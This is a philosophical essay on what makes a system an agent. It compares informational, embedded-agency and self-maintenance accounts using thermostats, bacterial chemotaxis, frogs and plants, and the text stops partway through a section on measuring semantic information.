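# What makes a system an agent, and whether very different agents could recognise one another

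## The two questions and the terms they need

An agent is a system that acts towards ends in its environment, which is everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects. People and other animals are standard examples of agents, and stones and rivers are standard examples of things that are not. There are many disputed cases, such as bacteria, plants, ant colonies, companies and thermostats. Philosophers, biologists, physicists and psychologists all rely on the concept of an agent, but they disagree about what a system needs to be one.

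Much of the disagreement concerns what makes a physical system an agent. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a thesis in artificial life (the study of life as it could be, mostly through simulation), Biehl (2018) notes that the same laws of physics determine what happens in a region of space whether or not it contains a human being. The laws alone therefore don't distinguish regions where something acts from regions where things merely happen. Yet the regions do differ, for example in that those containing humans tend to be far more dangerous. Biehl takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, and formally defines perception and action but not goals. Researchers have looked for what distinguishes agents in how a system uses stored information, how it maintains itself, how well goals and beliefs explain it, and how it responds to the consequences of its actions.

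A further question is whether two agents with very different concepts could each tell that the other is an agent. Humans have a lot of help in recognising other humans as agents, because they share a kind of body, a set of needs and most of their ways of dividing the world into things. It is unclear how much of that help an observer could lose and still judge correctly whether something is an agent.

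### The loop of sensing and acting

Most accounts of agency start from a loop. Something in the environment affects a sensitive part of the system. The effect changes the system's internal state, which also depends on what that state was before. The internal state then leads to an action, and the action changes the environment, or the system's place in it, which alters what the system senses next. With *e* for the environment, *s* for what the system senses, *m* for its internal state and *a* for its action, one turn of the loop looks like this:

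$$s_t = \text{sense}(e_t), \quad m_t = \text{update}(m_{t-1}, s_t), \quad a_t = \text{act}(m_t), \quad e_{t+1} = \text{change}(e_t, a_t)$$

The two middle steps make up the system's policy, the rule, explicit or not, that links what it has sensed to what it does. Environmental feedback occurs when an action's effects return to the system as new input. The scheme is broad enough that, interpreted loosely, it even fits a river, since the water reshapes the bed that directs its flow.

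An old-fashioned wall thermostat is a simple case. It contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when they warm up, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools enough, the strip closes an electrical contact and the heater starts. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the contact, and the heater stops. These thermostats usually turn the heater on a little below the chosen temperature and off a little above it. Between those two temperatures, whether the heater is running depends on which one the room reached last, and the thermostat keeps no other trace of the past.

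The bacterium *Escherichia coli* climbs gradients of food chemicals, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. It does this by alternating straight runs of about a second with tumbles of about a tenth of a second, which leave it pointing in a random direction. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, worked out why it would be hard for the cell to sense a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. In a gradient that bacteria follow readily, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell two micrometres long differ by one part in ten thousand. At low concentrations, only about 60 molecules would be near either end at a given moment, and chance alone makes that number vary by more than a tenth.

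Macnab and Koshland tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time rather than between their two ends. They took *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, and within a fifth of a second mixed the cells into liquid with a different concentration of the attractant serine. The new liquid was uniform by the time they observed the cells, so a cell comparing its two ends would have detected no difference. Yet after a sudden rise in concentration the cells swam unusually smoothly, in some cases for as long as five minutes, and after a sudden fall they tumbled wildly for about twelve seconds. Cells kept at a constant concentration swam at about the same speed whether it was high or low. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary memory.

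*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) later measured that memory in *E. coli* and found that a cell gives positive weight to the past second and negative weight to the three seconds before it, and responds to the difference. When attractant binds to a receptor, it makes an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA's activity promotes tumbling, so the current run lasts longer. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* identifies this methylation as the short-term memory. Mutants without these enzymes still react to attractant, but they no longer compare the present with the recent past.

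The bacterium's feedback loop also differs from the thermostat's, because a thermostat changes the room, while a bacterium in a static gradient changes only its own position. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) point out in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* that the rises and falls the bacterium senses in such a gradient come entirely from its own swimming.

### One function, different materials

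Philosophers of mind have a standard way to describe what a system does without mentioning what it is made of. It is a table of rules of the form "in this state, given this input, go to that state and produce that output", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces its use in theories of the mind to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. For a thermostat set to 20°C the whole table might be:

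| State | Input | Next state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 19°C or below | On | Start heater |
| Off | Above 19°C | Off | None |
| On | Below 21°C | On | None |
| On | 21°C or above | Off | Stop heater |

The metal strip satisfies this table by bending. A modern thermostat satisfies it with a bead of metal oxide, whose electrical resistance falls as it warms, and a chip that compares the reading with stored numbers. The two devices share hardly any materials, but their parts play the same causal roles. In functional realisation, a system has a property because its parts play the right causal roles, whatever they are made of.

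The idea is uncontroversial for thermostats and mousetraps, but less so for mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* covers more than fifty years of argument over whether, say, an octopus and a human could be in the same state of pain despite their different nervous systems. Memory is a less contentious example. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, suggests that humans have it because of the hippocampus, and bees because of quite different structures, the mushroom bodies. If agency works the same way, nothing rules out agents made of unfamiliar materials.

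Which roles would make something an agent and how far those roles extend into the world are separate questions. The table above is also true of a thermostat on a workbench, wired to a heater in another building. The thermostat still has its policy, but its actions no longer affect what it senses.

### Correlation and representation

People often say that a thermostat "registers" the temperature or that a bacterium "knows" it is heading towards food. Such talk runs together two relations. One is correlation, which Claude Shannon's theory of information measures. The information that two quantities *X* and *Y* carry about each other is

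$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent and grows as knowing one leaves less doubt about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli* in shallow gradients gets around a hundredth of a bit per second. A cell would need about one bit per run to know, before each decision to tumble, whether it was moving up or down the gradient. The cells still climbed at about two thirds of the maximum speed possible with so little information.

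Shannon information is symmetrical. The bend of the strip carries as much information about the temperature as the temperature carries about the bend, though nobody thinks the temperature stands for the bend. Mattingly and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem. Swimming creates the signal, so the two correlate even in a cell that does not respond to the signal. The researchers therefore had to separate the signal's influence on behaviour from behaviour's influence on the signal. This gives the correlation a direction, but it does not yet make any state of the cell *about* the food.

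A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides action by standing for it. The usual test is whether the state can be mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The state is directed at the paper but its content is *cat*, so it is mistaken. A mere correlation cannot be mistaken in this way. Feser (2010) illustrates the philosopher Fred Dretske's term "natural sign" with expanding metal, which indicates a rise in temperature because heat typically causes it in a law-like way. If something else stretched the metal, the correlation would be slightly weaker, but the expansion would not be a mistaken representation of the temperature.

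Suppose someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a freezing room. The strip bends, the heater stays off and the room gets colder. We could say that the strip is wrong about the room or that it is right about the air next to it, and both descriptions fit the statistics. To call it an error, we need a further fact about what the strip's bending is *for*, which the designer's purpose can supply in this case.

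Nobody designed the bacterium, but a chemical can play the part of the candle. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reports that the strongest attractants tend to be the nutrients that bacteria prefer. But *E. coli* also swims towards alpha-methylaspartate, a close relative of the amino acid aspartate that it can barely use as fuel. (Mattingly and colleagues used it to build their gradients.) If something in the cell stands for food, the cell is making a mistake when it swims towards this chemical. If it stands only for a rise in whatever binds the receptor, there is no mistake, and if it stands for nothing, the question does not arise. Teleological theories of content use natural selection to define what counts as a mistake. On these theories, a part's function is what past parts of its type were selected for doing, and a part can fail at its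 function. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) notes that CheA activity depends on past signals but is not necessarily the cell's representation of them.

### What "embedded" adds

Real agents are part of their environment, but the four-step loop treats the two as separate boxes joined by two arrows. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change.

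Much of the theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it in effect needs more computing power than any environment it considers could contain. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

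An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts in and represents, so the world can change the agent's policy as well as its input. For example, heat moves the thermostat's strip, but enough heat melts it. A mutation can remove a bacterium's ability to compare the present with the past.

The agent is also smaller than its world. Emmy cannot store a complete and accurate model of a world that includes her. In the textbook picture of learning, the learner starts with a list of possible worlds and crosses off those that the evidence refutes. This picture does not fit Emmy, because the true world is too big to be on her list.

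Finally, the boundary between a system and its environment is not given in advance. Alexei's controller separates him from the game, but nothing similar separates a thermostat from its surroundings. If the system is the strip and the contact, the heater belongs to the environment and the action is closing a switch. If the system includes the heater, the action is a flow of warm air. A cell membrane looks like a better boundary, though Emmy's case shows that physical boundaries do not settle everything. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether one of them controls both depends on where it draws the line around "itself". Biehl found no accepted formal method for picking out entities even in simulated worlds with simple, fully known laws. Many methods pick out patterns one moment at a time, and when two moving patterns collide,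 these methods cannot determine which pattern afterwards, if any, is the same one as before.

Demski and Garrabrant list another complication, which affects only agents that can reason about themselves. An agent that is certain what it will do gives every alternative a probability of zero. The standard way to work out an alternative's value is to condition on it, which would require the agent to divide zero by zero.

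### Concepts and grades of recognition

A conceptual scheme is the set of concepts an agent uses to sort and describe what it encounters. A fishing crew might class whales with tuna because both live in the open sea, while a zoologist classes whales with cows because of their ancestry. This difference is small, since either could learn the other's grouping from a short explanation. Philosophers dispute whether two schemes could differ so much that no explanation would let an agent with one scheme understand a concept from the other.

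"Recognising" an agent can mean three things, some much harder than others. An observer may detect the agent, which means correctly judging that the system is one. They may identify its goals, the ends it acts towards. Or they may translate its concepts, which means expressing in familiar terms how it sorts and describes things. Someone who has never seen Go can watch two players and be sure that both are pursuing a goal without knowing what counts as winning. They can learn the goal from the rules in an hour, but may need years to grasp what strong players mean when they call a group of stones "thin".

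With bacteria, by contrast, it is easier to study what the cells seek than to settle whether they are agents. Under a microscope, cells can be seen gathering where the concentration of aspartate is highest, and a gradient of alpha-methylaspartate helps to distinguish "seeks food" from "seeks whatever binds this receptor". People dispute whether there is an agent there to detect, and it is even more doubtful that it has any concepts to translate. Recognition can also be one-sided. Biologists have studied *E. coli* for well over a century, but no bacterium has recognised a biologist as an agent. For two agents to recognise one another, each must at least detect that the other is an agent, using whatever senses and concepts it has.

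## Agents as systems that store and use information

Many philosophers have tried to distinguish agents from other things by how they use information. On the informational view of agency, a system is an agent when its internal states carry information about its surroundings and cause its actions *because* they carry it. A stone that has lain in the sun all afternoon stores information and has effects, but it doesn't meet this condition. Its warmth at dusk carries information about the afternoon's weather and keeps frost off the grass next to it. The information makes no difference to this effect, because a stone from a hot oven would keep the frost off just as well, though its warmth would carry no information about the weather.

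The example of a mouse running from an owl supports this view. The owl has not touched the mouse, and the light reaching the mouse's eye has far too little energy to move its body. The light matters because light in that pattern usually comes from owls. If it usually came from bushes, the same nerves and muscles would carry the mouse away just as fast, but running would waste effort. An account of the nerves and muscles alone therefore does not explain why running works.

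*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* extends this reasoning to responses as rigid as reflexes and proposes a test that changes only the information a sensory state conveys. A crude version is to move a thermostat to the cellar while it still controls the heater upstairs. Its strip still bends and closes the contact, but the rooms upstairs no longer stay near 20°C. Information also limits what a system can achieve, whatever it is made of. For example, it limits how fast *E. coli* can climb a gradient.

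Dennett, Dretske and colleagues (1994), in *The explanatory role of information*, treat the mind as an information-driven control system. They use mutual information to give a state's meaning a role in explaining what the system does. Meaning does not obviously have such a role. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the word she is singing has a meaning, but the pitch and volume break the glass. Dretske, who used this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), wanted to show how the meaning of an internal state, unlike that of the soprano's word, could help explain the state's effects.

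### How an indicator comes to control behaviour

Dretske's answer starts by distinguishing two sorts of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with the thermostat in his house. When the temperature drops below 68°F, the thermostat turns on the heater. The drop is the *triggering* cause. The *structuring* cause is that somebody once wired the thermostat to the heater, which is why the drop makes it turn on the heater rather than the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske draws the same contrast with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are why moving the mouse has that effect.

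Dretske then argues that a piece of behaviour is the whole process of an internal state *C* causing a bodily movement *M*, not just *M*. Biologists can explain what triggered *C*, but someone who asks why you raised your arm wants to know why *C* causes *M* in you at all. Dretske thinks that what *C* means can help to explain this.

For Dretske, a state *indicates* a condition if, given certain fixed background conditions, the state occurs only when the condition holds. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) explains how learning can put such a state to use, with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them palatable. The reward strengthens the connection from that visual state to pecking, rather than one from some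 other state, because that visual state correlated with red pellets. The correlation has therefore helped to shape the bird's wiring.

Through learning, the visual state has come to cause pecking because it indicates red pellets. On Dretske's account, this gives the state the function of indicating them. If a red bead triggers the same state, the state fails to perform this function, and the bird misrepresents the bead as a pellet. Dretske is willing to call the state a simple belief. The matching desire is the bird's tendency to form such connections between a visual state and a behaviour when the behaviour results in a certain kind of stimulus, here a palatable one.

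Ludwig objects that the visual state's meaning cannot explain why the state came to cause pecking, because the state acquires its function, and so its meaning, only once it causes pecking. The explanation is the earlier fact that the state indicated pellets. He also points out that beliefs have no fixed output. Someone who believes you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want, and it is hard to see how reward could have connected the belief to all of these.

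Both objections are serious for a theory of human reasons, but less serious for an account of what makes something an agent at all. On the informational view, a state must cause action because it carries information, and in Ludwig's own retelling, the state's earlier indication explains that connection.

### Why Dretske excludes thermostats and plants

Dretske applied his account to agency in *Machines, plants and animals* (1999). Bauer quotes the central requirement in *Normativity without Artifice* (2007): "The thinking must explain the doing." It is not enough for a system to have thoughts and also do things.

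The thermostat fails this requirement even though it has information about the temperature. Its strip bends as the temperature changes, and the bending turns on the heater. The strip controls the heater because it indicates the temperature, but only because the installer knew that it did and chose it for that reason, so the thinking that explains the thermostat's behaviour was the installer's.

Dretske's plant is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower of western North America. Paige and Whitham found, in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia*, that the plants shift from darker to lighter flowers during the season, around when the hummingbirds leave. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers, and plants that shifted reproduced more successfully than those that did not. Dretske argues that the plant does not change colour *in order to* attract moths,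 because it would change colour whether or not this attracted any pollinators.

Dretske held that selection explains the make-up of a population and not the wiring of an individual. This is a reply to anyone who defends the plant by pointing out that its ancestors would have died out if the change had not attracted pollinators. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a classroom illustrates this reasoning. If a teacher admits only children who can already read, this explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why one of them, Sam, can read, since he learned at home. Likewise, selection explains why fields contain colour-changing gilias, but a particular gilia changes colour because of the genes it inherited. By contrast, the correlation with pellets rewired the individual bird.

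According to Butlin, Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske had not made clear why learning must establish the connection, when evolution or design could also do so. Butlin suggests that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into its initial form. The bird has this, because it now responds to something that neither its genes nor a designer specified. This is a better answer than the obvious one, that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. Butlin calls that answer unsatisfying, and it assumes the conclusion it is meant to support.

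However, the learning requirement has an odd consequence for creatures that have learned nothing. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses one that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and matches a normal human in every physical detail. On Dretske's account, it has no beliefs and performs no actions, even while it appears to be asking for directions. Butlin accepts that such a creature would not at first be an agent. Ludwig has the opposite intuition and thinks that if you became convinced you had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what you were doing by citing your reasons.

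Learning may not be enough to make a system an agent either. Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into a thousand categories. Training gives it internal patterns that correlate with, say, pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, the patterns come to cause the output "panda". AlexNet meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal. Butlin's remedy concerns what a system learns about the effects of its outputs, so it involves more than the use of information.

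### What the frog's state stands for

Other philosophers give evolution the role that Dretske reserves for learning. Their standard example is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving across the frog's field of view. A frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are mostly insects. It will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

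The frog's state correlates with small dark moving things and, a little less closely, with food, so correlation alone does not decide which of them the state stands for. The frog was wrong about the pellet if the state stands for food, but right and merely unlucky if it stands for small dark moving things, as Karen Neander has argued it does.

Ruth Millikan's solution, in *Biosemantics* (1989), is to look at the parts of the animal that use the state rather than those that produce it. The frog's state directs its tongue, which feeds its stomach. This arrangement helped the frog's ancestors to survive only when there was food in front of them, whether or not the food was dark. The state therefore means something like "food there", and it is an error when a pellet triggers it. Millikan does not require the state to be a reliable sign. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger,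 and a slap still means danger even if most slaps are false alarms.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives information a larger role than Millikan does. On his account, a state's content depends on which of its correlations most directly explains how the system achieves the outcomes it has the function of achieving. The frog's state correlates with dark specks, but this helps to feed the frog only because dark specks tend to be food, so the correlation with food explains the feeding more directly. Shea therefore interprets the frog's state much as Millikan does, but his account requires that the correlation existed and was useful, which brings it closer to the informational view than hers.

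Shea also does not have to choose between Dretske and the defenders of the plant. According to Butlin, Shea counts both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of function, because both can make a feature persist because of its effects. Such persistence is not enough on its own to give a feature a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning repairers is not the leak's function.

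Some philosophers doubt that natural selection can set a real standard. Bauer, who thinks it can, quotes William James's 1890 remark that survival enters physiology only as a hypothesis "made by an onlooker about the future". The frog's organs would work the same way even if they were leading it to its death. If James is right, the frog's behaviour is a "mistake" only in how we describe it. But even if he is wrong, Millikan and Shea have explained representation and not yet agency, since a heart can also fail at its function and, as Butlin notes, nobody considers the heart an agent.

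### Information users in physics

Quantum mechanics, as usually taught, describes what an observer outside a system will find when measuring it. This doesn't work when the system is the whole universe, so in *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (1990), the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle described observers as physical parts of the universe. They called such an observer an "information gathering and utilizing system", or IGUS, and gave human beings, individually and collectively, as examples.

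*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) summarises a simple design for an IGUS that Hartle developed later. The system has a row of memory registers, *P*₀ to *P*ₙ. When new data enter *P*₀, the older data move along one register and the oldest are erased. A process called *U* uses the registers to build a model of the surroundings. Another process, *C*, combines this model with the contents of *P*₀ to make a prediction and act on it. The design explains why an IGUS would treat the present differently from the past, although the laws of physics do not single out a present moment. If a frog's process *C* read from *P*₃ instead, the frog would snap at the place where the fly was three steps earlier.

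Barzegar and colleagues think that an IGUS is a special case of something simpler. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They set the bar for modelling very low, since any sorting of incoming data into categories will do. More complex agents also have feedback between their models, keep a record of past patterns and weigh them, or simulate situations they have never met. (Whether capable agents must have models in a richer sense is the subject of several theorems.)

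They also argue that such a model represents the system's surroundings in so far as it helps the system to deal with them through its actions. Resemblance isn't enough for representation, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. Resemblance is also symmetrical, whereas a model can represent something that doesn't represent the model in return.

This addition is sensible, but the account seems to count too many things as agents. Barzegar and colleagues rule out elementary particles because they have no parts to hold a structure, but later allow that a single electron would count as an agent, since it could categorise its interactions by its position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive and say that others may raise the threshold. But if "using a model" requires only that later behaviour depend on an earlier interaction, it is hard to see why the warm stone would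 not count too. Its temperature sorts afternoons into sunny and cloudy, and then affects the grass.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, set a higher threshold. They sort systems by how the output *R* depends on the input *I* over time, with ε standing for random noise. A Class I system has a fixed kind of response and no memory:

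$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\,I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The factor α may drift, but it never depends on the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows the system can work out the input from the output. A Class II system can store a trace of past inputs and change the input in ways that nobody can undo, for example by filtering it or applying a threshold. The transformation *T* itself stays fixed:

$$R(t) = T[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

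In a Class III system, the transformation changes with the system's own activity, according to a rule *G*:

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents. They do not think that every Class III system is an agent, and their examples include an electronic component.

They simulated one device from each class. For Class II they used a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. For Class III they added slow processes that adjust the memristor's sensitivity to its recent activity. When they fed in a smoothly oscillating signal and plotted output against input, the memristor kept tracing the same loop, a mark of memory. The adaptive version's loop gradually shifted. They then swept the signal from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured each device's sensitivity in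 four-second windows. The plain memristor's sensitivity settled to a constant, while the adaptive version's rose.

The Class I device was a thermostat, but the scheme classifies thermostats inconsistently. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang-bang" is engineers' slang for on/off control. Their definitions favour Class II because the input can't be recovered from the output. A heater runs whether the room is at 5°C or 18°C. A thermostat that switches on and off at different temperatures also has a little memory. The simulation doesn't settle the question, because its switch flips on a fixed schedule regardless of the input, which makes it a timer.

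Kagan and colleagues add that even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold belongs in Class I. That is true if the adjustments come from outside. But if the thermostat lowers its switch-off point whenever its last burst of heating overshot, its past output, through the overshoot, changes how it transforms the next input, as the Class III formulas describe.

The boundary between Classes II and III is also less firm than it looks. If we count the current transformation *T* as part of the system's internal state, and leave out the noise, we can write the Class III formulas as a single rule:

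$$(R_t,\ T_{t+1}) = F(T_t, I_t)$$

The rule *F* never changes, so the system is now a Class II system with a bigger memory. The class of *E. coli* also depends on how we describe it. Its behaviour fits Class II, because it applies one fixed weighting to the past four seconds. But the activity of its receptors affects how quickly enzymes add or remove methyl groups, which changes how the receptors respond to the next molecule, so a description of its chemistry puts it in Class III.

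One could still separate the classes by speed, counting fast changes as changes of state and slow ones as changes of rule, and in the adaptive memristor the two do run on different timescales. Membership of Class III would then be a matter of degree and would depend on which timescale an observer picks. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject the idea that agency is relative to an observer's frame of reference because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system.

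### Whether everything processes information

If a change of description can move a system from one class to another, then anything might count as an information processor under a suitable description. Putnam, who had turned against the theory of mind he helped to found, argued for this in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988).

His construction can be applied to a stone. Suppose a thermostat goes through the states Off, On, On, Off, Off, On in six successive minutes. Over the same six minutes, the molecules of a stone pass through six different arrangements, *p*₁ to *p*₆. If we define "Off" for the stone as being in *p*₁, *p*₄ or *p*₅, and "On" as being in *p*₂, *p*₃ or *p*₆, then the stone has gone through the thermostat's sequence of states, and each arrangement caused the next. We could do the same for any other sequence.

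John Searle made a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an interpreter and is not a physical feature of objects. If he is right, an account of agency based on information processing also depends on an interpreter, who is presumably already an agent.

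David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a table of states and inputs covers more than what actually happens. The thermostat's table implies that if the room had been warmer in the second minute, the thermostat would have stayed off. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify what the stone would have done under different conditions. It doesn't even cover the seventh minute, so we would have to observe the stone then and extend the definitions to fit.

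Chalmers saw that this was not quite enough. Imagine an object with a reliable internal clock, a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, and a record of every input so far. Each combination of time, dial setting and past inputs is a distinct physical state, so we could label the states in advance in a way that makes the "what if" statements true as well, even though the object only keeps time and stores its setting and inputs. Chalmers therefore added a requirement about causal structure. The states of most interesting computations have many parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. To carry out such a computation, an object needs a separate physical part for each of these, and the physical parts must affect one another in the way the computation specifies. Neither a wall nor a clock with a dial and a record has anything like this structure.

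Chalmers grants that every object carries out some very simple computation, so computation alone cannot distinguish agents from other things. A more demanding version of the informational view survives this objection. It requires an identifiable part of the system whose state varies with the surroundings, and changing that state must change what the system does. The state must also have come to control action because of what it varied with. The first condition excludes the arbitrarily grouped states of Putnam's stone. The last excludes the stone's warmth, which may keep frost off grass but did not come to do so because of what it varied with.

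### Verdicts on the thermostat and the bacterium

A thermostat meets all of these conditions if an installer can do the recruiting, but most defenders of the informational view don't allow that. For Dretske, a thermostat is not an agent because it never learned anything. For Kagan and colleagues, an ordinary thermostat belongs to one of the classes below agents because its way of responding never changes. Barzegar and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but by their definition a thermostat would be an agent of the simplest kind, since it sorts temperatures into two categories and acts on the result.

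The bacterium is the harder case. It gathers, stores and uses information about the gradient, and nobody designed or installed the mechanism for doing so. It is plainly an agent by Barzegar and colleagues' definition. Millikan and Shea could say that its internal signal represents something, because natural selection favoured cells in which that signal controlled the tumbling.

Fred Adams, who shares much of Dretske's outlook, holds that bacteria and plants have no cognition because they respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way. Segundo Ortin and Calvo dispute this for plants, whose behaviour they consider in many ways analogous to that of animals. Bacteria do not respond strictly to the here and now, since Macnab and Koshland's cells responded to a change that was already over. "Hardwired" is more accurate, since a cell inherits the machinery that compares present with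 past.

For Dretske, this puts a bacterium in the same position as the scarlet gilia, because its ancestors' success, rather than its own experience, explains why it has a useful connection. He would change his verdict only if an individual cell did something like what the bird does, such as swimming towards alpha-methylaspartate a few times, getting almost no fuel from it, and then no longer following it.

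## Agents as systems that keep themselves in existence

On the self-maintenance view of agency, a system is an agent when it acts to sustain the processes it consists of. Its goals come from this self-maintenance, so its actions succeed or fail depending on whether they sustain those processes. A bacterium that stops finding fuel, for example, can no longer replace its proteins or repair its membrane, and it soon dies. A thermostat's existence doesn't depend on what it does in this way. If it fails, the people in the room get cold, but the thermostat stays intact.

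The best argument for this view is that other sources of goals tend to presuppose an agent. A thermostat's goal of 20°C came from the person who set it. If that person's goals also had to come from a designer or an observer, we would have to ask where the designer or observer got theirs, and so on without end. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) makes a similar argument about boundaries. If something is a separate individual only because an observer separates it from its surroundings, then someone else must do the same for the observer, and the regress stops only if some systems separate themselves from their surroundings.

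Natural selection could supply goals without a designer, as in theories on which evolutionary history determines what a state represents. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) object that such theories don't apply to anything without ancestors shaped by selection, such as the first protocells or an organism that chemists build from scratch. A cell that formed by chance would need fuel as urgently as one that evolved.

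William James's worry about survival still applies, since the laws of physics hold whether a cell lives or dies. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that living things are precarious, meaning that they fall apart unless they keep working. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that continuing to exist is the intrinsic goal of metabolism. This may not satisfy James, but it does set survival apart from the many other standards an onlooker could apply to a cell, because a cell can fail any of those and still exist.

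### Three conditions and what they exclude

Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient. The first is individuality, which means the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails this condition because only the container holds it together. So does a "workplace" made of a desk, a lamp and a computer, which is a unit only because people find it useful to treat it as one.

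The second condition is that the system must be the source of its activity, which is hard to define. A system can be the source of an activity without supplying most of the energy for it. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, but gliding is still something the bird does. Statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes in its surroundings are also hard to rely on, because someone diving off a cliff moves in much the same way as someone falling off it, apart from a split second at the start.

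Their solution is that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. With *S* for the state of the agent and *E* for the state of the environment, they write:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other under a set of conditions *Q*. The third breaks the symmetry because, for some period *T*, the agent's state changes *p*, one or more of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles change whether there is rock under her feet, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable. The boundary between Kagan and colleagues' Classes II and III has the same weakness.

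The third condition is normativity. The system must regulate its activity by a standard that it can fail to meet, and the standard must come from its own organisation. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because the planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they aren't regulated by any standard, so they are not actions.

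| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets its own norm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

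They then describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three features. The system must be a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. It must also alter its coupling with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. The definition doesn't require cells or chemistry. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so by this definition life isn't necessary for agency.

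### Measuring the information that survival depends on

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition doesn't include a way to measure how far a system meets it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a measure that connects self-maintenance to information. They call the correlations between a system and its environment *syntactic* information, and the part that helps keep the system in existence *semantic* information.

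The calculation starts with a viability function, which assigns a number to how well the system still exists after some period τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau)$$

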